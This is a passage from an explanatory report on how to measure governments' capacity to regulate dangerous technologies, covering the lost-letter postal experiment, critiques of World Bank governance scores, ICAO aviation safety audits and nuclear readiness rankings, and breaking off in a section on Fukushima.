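The street had to be false because a postman might have left a letter on a real street anyway, and the researchers could not have told whether he had delivered it or thrown it away. The envelope held a single page in English, marked confidential and asking for an urgent reply, so that anyone who opened it would find a reason to return it and nothing to steal.

An international convention requires all 159 countries to return undeliverable letters at the sending country's expense, so a poor country saved no postage by throwing them away. Postal workers also could not demand a bribe from a sender on another continent.

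The researchers checked for returned letters every weekday until 4 February 2012. To calculate the average time, they treated letters that never came back as having arrived on that last day. Most of the figures below come from their article, and Britain's comes from Chong and colleagues' full list of countries.

| Country or group | Letters returned | Returned within 90 days | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|
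| All 159 countries | 59% | 35% | 228 |
| High-income countries | 85% | 60% | 126 |
| Low-income countries | 32% | 9% | 336 |
| United States | 100% | 100% | 16 |
| Norway | 100% | 90% | 53 |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 20% | 134 |
| Russia | 0% | 0% | 419 |

Twenty-one countries returned all ten letters, including Japan and Germany but also Algeria and Uruguay. Sixteen countries, including Egypt and Panama, returned none. El Salvador returned all ten in an average of 39 days, while neighbouring Honduras returned one.

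Ten letters are a small sample. If each letter to a country has the same independent chance of coming back, a country that returns nine of them has a true rate between about 61 and 99 percent, with 90 percent confidence. One that returns all ten could still have a true rate as low as 74 percent. So the share of letters returned distinguishes Norway from Russia but not from Britain, although Norway was clearly faster than Britain. Researchers would need to send about 60 letters in each round to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an improvement from 60 to 80 percent.

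Equipment explains some of the results. Where a postcode database includes street names, a sorting machine can detect a false street immediately. Together, these databases, the number of letter boxes per employee, the alphabet and the distance from the United States accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in postal output per worker. Distance mattered most for the 90-day results, so remote countries looked somewhat less efficient than they were.

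Management seemed to matter too. Among countries with similar equipment, those where the Gothenburg experts reported a more professional bureaucracy returned more letters. A difference in the professionalism index as large as the one between India and Japan went with roughly twice the output per worker. Higher relative pay for officials made no clear difference. Chong and colleagues caution that they cannot show cause and effect, because other features of a country could improve both its management and its postal service.

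Chong and colleagues also support their measure by citing a finding by the economists Efraim Benmelech and Nittai Bergman that countries with efficient post offices make fuller use of their aircraft, whether the airlines are public or private. But this could equally mean that the measure reflects how well organisations of any kind are run in a country, and not the quality of its government in particular.

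The experiment by Chong and colleagues is probably a good test of whether a state gets a routine task done when nobody gains from its failure. Safety inspection is different, because an airline or a reactor operator can gain a great deal from a lenient inspector. Since the experiment rules out bribery and political pressure, it measures efficiency separately from them but cannot detect regulatory capture.

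### Whether ratings follow the economy

Experts may rate a government highly because its economy is booming, an error known as a halo effect. Kurtz and Schrank (2007), in *Growth and Governance: Models, Measures, and Mechanisms*, argued that this error affects the World Bank's scores. They found that, among about 100 countries, those whose economies had grown faster over the previous two years scored higher for government effectiveness, after controlling for income, population and education. They concluded that growth was more likely to improve governance than the reverse.

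Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2006), who produced the scores at the time, defended them against this criticism in *Growth and Governance*. They first repeated the analysis for all six scores in seven different years. In 32 of the 42 regressions, faster recent growth went with a significantly higher score. For government effectiveness in 2005, a country that had grown five percentage points a year faster than another scored about 0.2 higher, around two thirds of a typical margin of error.

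They then used the logarithm of income, which fits the scores better, and replaced the measure of education with secondary school enrolment, which is available for about 150 countries. Only six of the 42 regressions now gave a significant positive result, and seven gave a significant negative one.

Kaufmann and colleagues also argued that if effective governments stay effective and their economies grow faster for decades, countries with good scores will tend to have grown recently as well, even if the experts ignored the economic news. When they added growth over the previous 20 years to the analysis, recent growth was significant in only one year out of five. Using Kurtz and Schrank's own method, they calculated that the halo would explain at most 5.6 percent of the differences in government effectiveness between countries.

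The reply shows that recent growth cannot account for much of the overall ranking, but not which of the two changes removed the effect, since Kaufmann and colleagues made both at once. An average over 150 countries also reveals little about how experts rate one country during a boom or a crisis. The same error could easily affect a study of safety if experts rate a government lower because one of its reactors has just melted down. Researchers can avoid that by using ratings from before the accident.

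A related complaint is that the scores reflect the views of business. Kurtz and Schrank, in *Conceptualizing and Measuring Institutions*, an early conference draft, point out that the rule of law score covers courts, contracts and police but largely leaves out the inspectorates for food, medicines, workplaces and the environment. Kaufmann and colleagues answer that firms and other people rank governments similarly. Their survey of executives correlates at 0.70 with a survey of households in 23 African countries, but at only 0.52 with one in Latin America. They attribute the lower figure to a vague question about trust in government. This is a fair answer to the charge that executives have unusual opinions, but it does not address the inspectorates, which the survey questions largely leave out.

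### Six scores or one

Countries that score high on one of the World Bank's six governance indicators tend to score high on the others. Langbein and Knack (2010), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None?*, used factor analysis, which looks for a common pattern behind several variables, and concluded that the six appear to measure a single broad concept. They found that the data also fit a model in which some aspects of governance cause others, such as weak accountability leading to corruption.

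Kaufmann and colleagues objected in *Response to: "The Worldwide Governance Indicators: Six, One, or None"* (2010) that both tests only restate the correlation. People with more education earn more, perhaps because education teaches useful skills or perhaps because clever people do well both in school and at work. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right, but nobody concludes from it that education and earnings are the same thing.

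The logic of that reply is sound, but it does not help anyone who wants to know which score matters for safety. When a regression includes two variables that correlate at r, the uncertainty about each one's separate effect grows by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

If two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their estimated effects are about 2.3 times as large as they would be if the scores were uncorrelated. A researcher would need about five times as many countries to regain the same precision, and the world has only about 200. A claim that one of the six scores drives an outcome therefore deserves suspicion when the study includes several of them.

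### Whether the scores deserve their names

A measure has construct validity if it captures the thing it is named after. In *What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?*, Thomas (2009) asked whether the indicators have construct validity, and whether their data measure the wrong thing, rather than measuring the right thing poorly. Even precise data are no use if they measure something other than what the user needs to know.

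Psychologists developed three tests of whether a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. The definition of the concept should follow from a theory, the measure should correlate with things the theory connects to the concept, and it should not correlate with things the theory says are separate. Thomas argued that nobody had shown that the World Bank's scores pass these tests.

Kurtz and Schrank list three successive definitions of the rule of law and note that Italy's score fell from 0.97 in 1996 to 0.37 in 2006, a drop of more than four times the later score's standard error. They could not tell whether Italy or the definition had changed. Italy's score could also have fallen because other countries improved, since the method used at the time set the world average at zero every year.

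In *Response to "What Do the Worldwide Governance Indicators Measure?"* (2009), Kaufmann and colleagues replied that scholars do not agree on what governance means, so waiting for an accepted definition would prevent anyone from measuring it. They also thought the correlation tests were biased. If a researcher who believes that corruption holds back development chooses the measure of corruption that correlates best with income, the data will support the theory because they were selected for that correlation. They added that Thomas had not shown that a better definition would change any country's score.

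The warning about circularity is right, but a researcher can avoid the problem by checking a measure against one set of facts and then using it to explain another. The letters are suitable for this because checking a score against postal efficiency does not fit it to data on plane crashes. Chong and colleagues report that the share of letters returned correlates at 0.56 with a commercial rating of bureaucratic quality and at −0.63 with executives' complaints about red tape. These correlations show that ratings contain information about what governments do.

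The third test goes less well. The letter results correlate at 0.64 with the World Bank's score for voice and accountability, which is supposed to measure citizens' say over their rulers, and this link is at least as strong as the one with bureaucratic quality. Either accountable governments run better post offices or, as seems likely, both scores partly reflect some wider advantage of successful countries. Chong and colleagues found that most such links remain after allowing for income, so wealth alone does not explain them.

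### Experts who copy one another

If analysts read each other's reports, nine ratings may contain little more information than two. When the errors of any two of n equally precise sources correlate at ρ (rho), an average of them is only as good as this number of independent sources:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Nine sources with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 9/5, or 1.8, independent sources. The true margin of error would be more than twice as wide as the one calculated by treating all nine as independent.

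*Worldwide Governance Indicators Project* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi, 2007) responds to eleven criticisms, including doubts about whether expert ratings are independent of one another. The most useful evidence comes from a survey of executives, who have little reason to consult the experts. In Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison for 2005, this survey correlated at between 0.73 and 0.88 with six commercial rating agencies, and at 0.74 with another survey of executives. If the agencies had mostly been copying each other's mistakes, the executives should have agreed with them less.

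This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but executives and analysts can still make the same errors. Household surveys are a better check where they exist. It is safest to treat the published ranges as the smallest plausible ones.

### When a score becomes a target

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked about 190 economies by how easily a firm could do things such as register, pay taxes and enforce a contract. Because the index relied heavily on laws and official procedures, a minister could raise a country's rank by changing the rules it counted. India's government publicly aimed for the top 50, and the country climbed from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 one. The data for India came from Delhi and Mumbai, so they could not show whether doing business had become easier in the rest of the country.

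The index's producers also came under pressure. The Bank suspended publication in 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and ended the index in September 2021. The law firm WilmerHale reported that Bank staff had altered China's figures for the 2018 edition, which kept the country in 78th place instead of 85th. At the time, the Bank was asking its member governments, including China's, for more capital. WilmerHale attributed the change to pressure from the Bank's leaders, though Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected its account of her role.

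Jiang and colleagues consider perception data harder to manipulate. Such data offer some protection against what ministers did to Doing Business, but not against interference with the figures themselves. Publishing the data and code, as the World Bank does for most of its governance scores, makes interference easier to catch.

Direct tests have a similar weakness. The letter experiment worked partly because post offices did not know they were being tested. If it became an annual ranking, a government could tell its sorters to look out for envelopes from the New Hampshire business school used in the experiment. Similarly, an index of AI readiness that gave points for publishing a strategy would encourage governments to publish one just to raise their scores.

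### Matching the measure to the purpose

The errors in this table are rough estimates. The first uses the typical margin of error for a World Bank score with nine sources, and the second assumes that about 60 percent of letters come back.

| Purpose | Suitable measure | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking countries | The World Bank's government effectiveness score with its 90 percent range, or Hanson and Sigman's estimate for years before 1996 | About ±0.3 for the World Bank score, where 1 is the standard deviation between countries, and more if sources share mistakes |
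| Tracking one country | The same records or direct test, repeated under the same rules | About ±25 percentage points with ten letters, and ±10 with 60 |
| Explaining an outcome | Expert answers about one practice, such as merit hiring, from before the outcome occurred | Random error may hide about a third of the effect, and national income may create a false link |
| Auditing an agency | Direct examination of that agency's staff, files and inspections | A small sample may miss faults, and an agency that knows what auditors will check can prepare for it |

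## Auditing a safety regulator directly, as aviation does

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits how well governments oversee their airlines, airports and air traffic control. It started the programme in 1999, after accidents had risen and it expected them to rise further as traffic grew. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 states. The programme is the most complete attempt to measure how well governments can regulate one dangerous technology.

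ICAO audits the national authorities that are supposed to inspect airlines, not the airlines themselves. Its audits therefore measure safety oversight, meaning a government's work of setting safety rules, licensing and inspecting those who use the technology, and getting faults corrected.

### The eight critical elements

ICAO divides safety oversight into eight "critical elements". Each score below is the percentage of audit questions that a state satisfied, averaged over 159 states. The scores come from ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which presents results up to the end of 2024.

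| Element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's international standards | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. Agency | An authority with defined tasks and enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified staff | Minimum qualifications and continuing training for technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
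| 5. Guidance | Manuals, equipment and transport for inspectors, and advice for the industry | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| 6. Licensing | Checks on people and companies before they begin work | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Planned inspections after they have begun | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety problems | A process that gets faults corrected in time, with penalties if necessary | 55.1 | 57.1 |

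Someone who wants to start an airline should encounter all eight elements of safety oversight. The law requires a certificate and lets inspectors into the hangar, and the regulations specify how the airline must train its pilots. An agency has the people and money to handle the application. Its inspectors know the type of aircraft and work from an up-to-date manual. They check the airline's training and maintenance before it carries passengers, and again in later years. If they find worn brakes, they make sure the airline replaces them or stops flying.

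Many states fell far short of this when ICAO began auditing whole oversight systems in 2005. *President's Message* (2007), an AeroSafety World column by the head of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, gives results for the first 53 states. About half had too few inspectors for airline operations, often because airlines paid better. Forty percent did not properly review an airline's training manuals before certifying it, and 68 percent had no formal programme for checking on airlines afterwards. Besides causing staff shortages, low pay can encourage regulatory capture. ICAO's third element covers both problems by recommending that states pay enough to keep qualified people and requiring them to give staff guidance on conflicts of interest.

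### From audit questions to a percentage

The auditors work through a list of "protocol questions", 790 of them in the edition ICAO used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one critical element and to one of eight areas, such as pilot licensing, airworthiness or accident investigation. The state must support its answers with evidence, and the auditors mark a question "not satisfactory" if the evidence is insufficient.

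ICAO then calculates the state's Effective Implementation (EI), the share of applicable questions that it satisfies:

EI (%) = satisfactory questions / applicable questions × 100

Suppose that 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country, mostly because it does not design or build aircraft. If it satisfies 490 of the other 700, its EI is 490/700 × 100 = 70 percent. Nigeria got the same score in an audit, which is slightly above the world average for 2024. The trade publication Aviation Metric reported the result under the headline *Nigeria’s NCAA fails ICAO audit, gets 70%*, because the country had missed a pass mark of 75.

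A country's EI can change even if its oversight stays the same. If the country in the example began to build light aircraft, 40 more questions might apply to it. Its EI would then be 490/740, or 66 percent, until it satisfied some of them, even though it supervised its airlines as before. ICAO also recalculates every state's EI when it revises the questions.

Because every question counts equally, a missing form can lower the score as much as a missing inspection. Suppose that 250 of the country's 700 questions concern licensing, surveillance and the resolution of problems, and that it satisfies 125 of those. It scores 50 percent on supervising the industry and 81 percent (365 out of 450) on the laws, offices and manuals that support it, but its overall score is still 70 percent. ICAO therefore calculates a separate EI for elements 6 to 8, and another for "priority" questions, those with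 the most effect on operational safety. These two figures are the first to check when judging a particular regulator. The public viewer on ICAO's *USOAP Results* page shows the latest score by technical area.

EI has a clear advantage over the World Bank's government effectiveness score, because it is based on documents, interviews and visits to the agency concerned, and it shows what is wrong. But it is biased towards what a state can document. ICAO can close some findings without a visit, mainly those about laws, regulations and written procedures. A government can therefore raise its score faster by hiring lawyers than by hiring inspectors. States also have time to prepare, because ICAO published the latest edition of its questions more than eight months before auditors were due to start using it.

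### Good laws and weak enforcement

Average EI rose from 62.47 percent in 2014 to 68.67 percent in 2024. The first five elements, which cover the oversight system a state sets up, rose by an average of 9.6 percentage points, while the last three, which cover how the state uses that system, rose by 3.7. In 2024 the average state satisfied 78.3 percent of the questions about its aviation law but only 57.1 percent of those about resolving safety problems, a gap that had grown by more than two percentage points in ten years.

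The contrast is sharpest in Western and Central Africa. States there averaged 82.6 percent for legislation, close to the 84.5 percent average in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. But they averaged 35.7 percent for resolving safety problems, about half the European and North Atlantic average of 70.5 percent.

A parliament can pass a good aviation law by copying most of it from another country, but the state must then keep the law up to date and enforce it. ICAO found that 35 percent of the states that adopted or adapted foreign regulations had no thorough process for keeping them in line with its standards. Enforcement costs money every year, and eventually it requires an official to ground an aircraft owned by the state or by someone with powerful friends.

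The scores help somewhat to distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of will. Between 2014 and 2024, the score for qualified staff rose by 14.7 points, more than any other element, while the score for resolving safety problems rose by only 2. If untrained staff had been the main obstacle, enforcement should have improved more. New inspectors may take time to make a difference. Part of the gain in the staff score may also reflect better paperwork more than better staff, since that element covers qualification requirements and training records, while the element on the agency covers staff numbers. But in ICAO's region for North America, Central America and the Caribbean, the staff score rose by about 10 points while the resolution score fell by 7, which is hard to explain by training alone.

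Accident investigation scores lowest of the eight areas, at 56.1 percent. Many states lack the laws, people and money to investigate a crash properly, which makes it hard for them to learn from one.

Of 89 repeat audits between 2014 and 2024, 50 produced a higher EI than the previous audit, by an average of 20.8 points, and 39 produced a lower one, by an average of 15.3. The average change was a gain of 4.9 points. This is thin evidence that states tend to improve with every audit, as ICAO infers. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would still occur nearly three times in ten. The published distribution of changes implies a margin of error of almost five points on the average gain, so the gain only just differs from zero. ICAO also considers states' reported progress when it decides which to revisit, which probably favours states that have improved.

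In 47 of the 89 cases, the score rose or fell by 15 points or more. Some of these governments must have changed, while others may have prepared better or worse for the audit, or met stricter auditors. Either way, an EI from an audit eight years ago is poor evidence of what a regulator can do today, so anyone who quotes a score should give its date.

### Whether well-governed countries oversee aviation better

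If a country's general quality of government shapes its individual regulators, the World Bank's scores should predict EI. *Governance and effectiveness in aviation safety oversight* (2026), an article in *Transportation Research Interdisciplinary Perspectives*, tests this with the scores for government effectiveness and regulatory quality. It first uses factor analysis to check whether the data behind each score reflect a single quality, then uses a structural equation model to estimate how strongly each quality is associated with EI.

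Both scores passed the first step. The second step showed a link between governance and EI, mainly for government effectiveness. This makes sense because the regulatory quality score focuses on private business. But the two scores overlap, so the finding that governance matters is more reliable than the finding about which part matters more. National income could also explain some of the link, since rich countries can afford both a good civil service and well-paid inspectors.

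Some states that the World Bank rates very low for government effectiveness still do well in ICAO's audits. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2013) lists North Korea, Sudan, Venezuela and Zimbabwe among the states whose EI exceeded the world average, then 61 percent. Their aviation regulators may be islands of excellence like the ones Fukuyama described in Brazil, or their governments may be good at producing documents for auditors. Either way, a national score cannot replace the audit, though it is a reasonable guide to where auditors should look first, which is one use that the 2026 article recommends.

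### Whether better oversight prevents crashes

ICAO has long maintained that the quality of safety oversight is related to accident rates. In 2007 it presented an analysis of accident rates by region, and AeroSafety World called their relationship with weak licensing, surveillance and resolution of problems "extraordinarily strong". *Monitoring Safety* (Werfelman, 2012) reported that ICAO stated in 2011 that EI "was shown to correlate with accident rates".

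Even a strong correlation between regions is weak evidence. There are only a few regions, and they differ in wealth, weather, airports and the age of their aircraft as well as in oversight. Their accident rates are also unstable. Africa's rate fell from 16.8 accidents per million departures in 2010 to 5.3 in 2012 as the number of accidents fell from 17 to 5, and no regulator improves that fast. Oceania had below-average EI in 2012 and no accidents on scheduled flights. The regional EI counts a small island state as much as Australia, whereas the accident rate depends mostly on the countries with the most flights.

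Comparing individual countries gives more data points but fewer accidents in each. If two countries each have 100,000 departures a year, and their accident rates are 2 and 4 per million departures, we should expect two accidents in the first and four in the second over ten years. But if accidents occur independently, there is a 27 percent chance that the more dangerous country will have no more accidents than the safer one in that time.

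A crash may also be weak evidence about the regulator of the country where it happens. In its regional figures for 2012, ICAO assigned each accident to the place where it occurred. That method counts the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 against Indonesia and Ethiopia, although a central cause was a flight control system in a design that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that another US agency would investigate the FAA's oversight. The United States was listed among states with above-average EI, so a good audit score doesn't rule out a serious failure. Questions about written guidance on conflicts of interest are also unlikely to detect regulatory capture.

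Better evidence comes from *Flying safe* (Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker, 2025), a study of airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016. It grouped airlines by home country, which avoids blaming the country where an aircraft happens to crash, and allowed for each airline's finances, since a company short of money may spend less on maintenance. The study was mainly about company boards, but it also found that airlines had better safety records if they were based in countries with stricter legal regulation, stronger law enforcement and better air transport infrastructure. This supports the idea that enforcement matters, though the evidence is more about a country's laws and policing in general than about ICAO's audit score. The study is also observational, so other advantages of well-policed countries may account for part of the result.

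*Political Turbulence and Aviation Safety* examined accidents worldwide from 1996 to 2022 and found more in politically unstable countries. It proposes that this is because instability weakens regulation, training and maintenance. That is plausible, but instability could also cause accidents in other ways, such as through damage to airports.

ICAO's most recent argument for the audits compares fatal accidents since 1975 with a projection that applies the lowest fatal accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to each year's traffic. Since 1999, actual accidents have been far below the projection. But this assumes that flying would have become no safer after 1999 without the audits, although it had been getting safer for decades. ICAO itself also credits technology and other safety measures.

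Arnold Barnett of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has estimated the risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world will die on it. His estimates, reported in newmobility.news' *MIT* (2024), allow a fairer comparison.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
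| Decade to 2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

In the two decades before the audits began, the risk fell by a factor of 3.7 (from 1 in 350,000 to 1 in 1.3 million). Had it kept falling at that pace, it would have reached about 1 in 4.8 million in the decade to 2017. It actually reached 1 in 7.9 million, so the decline sped up. The audits may have contributed, but so may better aircraft and equipment. Barnett attributes the long decline mainly to technology.

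Changes in the accident rate over time also provide little evidence that the audits work. *Accident rate virtually unchanged in 10 years* (Fredericks, 2011) reported ICAO's own finding that the global accident rate had barely changed over roughly the programme's first decade. That rate includes non-fatal accidents, so it can stay level while the risk of death falls. The rate was lower in 2023, at 1.87 accidents per million departures, but AirlineRatings' *Aviation Safety Needs Renewed Focus* gives 2.56 for 2024.

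A country with a weak regulator can also import safety by buying aircraft designed and tested under another country's supervision and sending its pilots abroad for training. According to MIT News, Barnett found that the risk of death in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million boardings both for the countries with the best safety records and for a second group that includes Brazil, India and Turkey. A single crash in China caused 123 of the two groups' 153 deaths, so the match may be partly luck. The risk was much higher in the remaining countries, but it too had roughly halved. When countries with very different regulators improve at a similar pace, a shared cause such as better aircraft is likely.

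The audits therefore measure oversight much better than they predict crashes. Weak enforcement very probably makes flying more dangerous, but nobody has shown how many accidents a ten-point rise in EI would prevent.

### What makes auditing work in aviation

Aviation produces a lot of information about safety. The figures for 2024 include 95 accidents, ten of them fatal, and imply about 37 million scheduled departures. That is too few accidents to rank most countries by their crashes, but enough for investigators to see which faults recur worldwide, and so which questions an auditor should ask. Inspectors can also check an airline's maintenance records and watch its crews at work without waiting for a disaster.

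States have also agreed on what good practice is. ICAO's members are parties to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international aviation, and ICAO derives its questions from the technical standards in the treaty's annexes. Auditors in Peru and Pakistan can therefore use the same list. The eight elements contain little that is specific to aircraft, and a government could organise its oversight of advanced AI around them, but the 790 questions depend on decades of agreement about details such as how to certify a mechanic.

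ICAO cannot fine a government or close an airline, but other states can refuse to let a country's aircraft in. A transport minister who might ignore an auditor's letter has to respond when the national airline loses its most profitable routes. The European Commission keeps a list of airlines banned from operating in the European Union. The FAA rates whole countries, and it downgraded the states of the Eastern Caribbean for failing to meet international standards. Airlines from a downgraded country cannot start new services to the United States.

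Publishing audit results adds to that pressure. By mid-2008, every member state had agreed to publish its results, according to AeroSafety World (2008), although each could choose between a full report and a one-page chart.

This pressure is weakest where a country has few international flights to lose. The audits also do not reach every state. ICAO postponed ten audit activities between 2022 and 2024 at the request of the states involved. It has never audited Somalia, South Sudan or Yemen, and it has examined Afghanistan and Iraq only through documents. In 2013 it said such gaps were mainly due to United Nations travel restrictions. The countries too dangerous for auditors to visit probably have some of the weakest oversight, so the true world average is likely lower than the published one.

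## Judging whether a country can run nuclear power safely

Nuclear power stations have had three severe accidents, by the usual count: Three Mile Island in the United States (1979), Chernobyl in the Soviet Union (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011). That is too few to rank countries by, so analysts who want to know whether a country is fit to run reactors mostly look at its institutions. This approach has some justification, because the root cause of a safety incident is often neither technical nor the fault of one person, according to *The Mutual Impact of Nuclear Regulatory Bodies and License Holders* (2024), from the intergovernmental Nuclear Energy Agency.

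### How little a clean record proves

A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. If severe accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, then

chance of no accident in n reactor-years = e^(−rate × n)

If severe accidents occur at a rate of about 3/n per reactor-year, the chance of seeing none in n reactor-years is 5 percent. A record of n reactor-years without a severe accident therefore rules out, at 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 3/n.

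A country that has run 25 reactors for 20 years without a severe accident has 500 reactor-years of experience. The upper limit on its severe accident rate is then 3/500 = 0.006 per reactor-year, or one accident every 167 reactor-years. At that rate, a country with 25 reactors should expect a severe accident about every seven years. Hardly anyone would accept that risk, but the country's record cannot rule out a rate just below it.

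The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores (three of them at Fukushima), or one per 4,000 reactor-years. A country ten times as dangerous as this average would still have a 29 percent chance of running 25 reactors for 20 years, or 500 reactor-years, without a meltdown. A country would need 12,000 reactor-years without a meltdown to show with 95 percent confidence that it was no worse than average, which would take 25 reactors 480 years.

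By early 2011, Japan had accumulated about 1,500 reactor-years without a severe reactor accident. This record ruled out only accident rates above one per 500 reactor-years. It was still consistent with a severe accident every nine or ten years across the country's 54 reactors.

Smaller incidents are more common, but the counts are unreliable. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) reports that the worldwide number rose from 0.55 a year in the industry's early decades to 3.6 a year between Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, then fell to slightly above two. But *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that the rate has fallen since the 1970s, and calls for more rigorous and open data. Part of the difference may come from whether incidents are counted per year or per reactor. Comparing countries by incident counts is harder still, because a country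 that hides its incidents will look safer than one that reports them.

Engineers can also calculate a plant's risk from its design, by estimating how often each part fails and which combinations of failures would damage the core. But these calculations largely underestimate the losses that incidents have caused, according to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*. Engineers also tend to assume that parts meet the standards on their certificates, but in South Korea some did not.

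### Scoring countries for readiness

Michael Ford and Ahmed Abdulla compared 126 countries over 2001–2015. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Many Countries Are Ready for Nuclear-Powered Electricity?*, they first sorted countries by the size of their electricity grids, because one large reactor can destabilise a small grid when it stops. They considered ordinary reactors of about a gigawatt for grids above 10 gigawatts, micro-reactors of up to 20 megawatts for grids below 500 megawatts, and small modular reactors for grids in between.

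Ford's doctoral thesis, *Studies in Nuclear Energy* (2017), lists nine inputs for an earlier version of the analysis. Three describe energy: fossil generation, renewable generation, and the share of the grid that one new reactor would make up. Three are economic: national income, income per person, and trade. The other three are World Bank scores for government effectiveness, political stability, and control of corruption.

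Ford and Abdulla combined such inputs using data envelopment analysis, which compares countries on several measures without setting the weight of each measure in advance. The numbers below come from Ford's worked example, with labels added.

| Country | Economy | Institutions | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 1.7 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 1.33 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 1 |
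| E | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The first step is to find the countries that no other country, or mixture of countries, beats on both measures. Here these are D and E, which form the "frontier" and score 1. Each remaining country's score is the number by which both its figures would have to be multiplied to reach the frontier. C scores 1.33, because at 1.33 times its present figures its institutions would match D's 8. B would reach the frontier at about 6.8 and 3.4, the figures for a mixture of roughly one quarter D and three quarters E, so it scores 6.8/4 = 1.7. To separate D from E, Ford then scores each against a frontier drawn without it, which gives 0.64 for D and 0.86 for E.

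The method can rate a country highly for one great strength, even if the country is weak elsewhere. E's institutions are as weak as B's, yet E is on the frontier because no country has a stronger economy. In Ford's results, China was one of six countries that set the frontier, although it was outside the top half for institutions. Turkmenistan and Cuba ranked above Malaysia, probably because political stability was one of the three institutional measures and a dictatorship can be very stable. Letting one strength offset other weaknesses is a serious flaw in a safety assessment, because a big economy does not make up for a regulator that can't refuse approval.

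The choice of method also changes what the ranking measures. Ford's combined ranking correlated at 0.99 with institutional performance alone. When Ford gave all nine inputs equal weight, the economy dominated, and the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.69. Data envelopment analysis sets the weights without expert judgment, but the World Bank scores that go into it consist largely of expert judgment. The abstract of Carleton University's *New methods for evaluating energy infrastructure development risks* (2021), which credits the method with removing the need for expert judgment, is therefore right only about the weights.

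Ford and Abdulla's main finding is that more than 80 percent of the potential growth in demand for low-carbon electricity is in Asian, Middle Eastern and North African countries whose economies or institutions may be too weak for them to run nuclear power on their own. Most new reactors, by contrast, would go to countries in the top half for both economic and institutional strength. Vietnam, Malaysia, Brunei, Oman and Qatar were above the median on both measures, while Thailand and Saudi Arabia did well economically but less well institutionally.

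These judgments are relative, so half of all countries will be in the bottom half however well they are governed. The calculation also doesn't use accident or inspection results. In Ford's earlier version, Russia and India were in the bottom quarter for institutions, though both have run reactors for decades. Either their reactors are more dangerous than their recent records suggest, or a national score is a poor guide to the agencies in charge of the reactors. By the 3/n rule, their records are too short to show which is true.

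A decade earlier, Jewell (2011) took a simpler approach in *Ready for nuclear energy?*, comparing the 52 countries that had told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) they were interested in a first nuclear plant with countries that already had one. The countries with plants were typically larger, richer and more stable, and had high government effectiveness. Ten of the 52 closely resembled them. Another ten were so unstable that their prospects were uncertain, 14 had lower capacities and would need especially strong international help, and 18 were unlikely to build a plant at all.

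Jewell's comparison shows which countries are likely to build reactors, not which would run them safely. Its group of countries with established nuclear programs included Japan, and the article appeared in a March 2011 journal issue, the same month as the Fukushima accident. Eight of Ford's ten best-placed newcomers were also in Jewell's top ten, but both rankings used national wealth and government scores, so neither independently confirms the other. Ford's ranking shared three quarters of its top 50 countries with a 2015 ranking by Black and Shropshire, but the order of the two lists was almost unrelated.

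Newer studies of countries with nuclear programmes have not established whether better governance makes plants safer. *Institutional and Structural Determinants of Nuclear Energy Development* covers 38 countries and links the quality of governance to steady operation and lasting investment. But steady operation doesn't establish safety, since a plant can also run steadily when nobody makes it stop for repairs. *Institutional Legitimacy and Sustainable Nuclear Energy Governance* (2026) scores ten countries for trust, equity, transparency and inclusion, and reports that those with higher scores comply better with regulations. It reports only an association, and it measures compliance rather than accidents. Its definition of trust also includes confidence in compliance mechanisms, so the score and the outcome partly overlap. One of the ten countries, Egypt, is still building its first power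 reactors.

### Fukushima and the regulator that replaced the old one

In 2010 the World Bank ranked Japan in the top fifth of countries for government effectiveness. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi, and three of them melted down. Japan's parliament appointed a commission of inquiry, which held 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission described the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's owner, TEPCO, as regulatory capture.

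According to the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, the nuclear regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about it, but gave no specific instructions. The report also says that regulators had earlier told operators they need not plan for a long blackout, and then asked the operators to supply the justification. NISA was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

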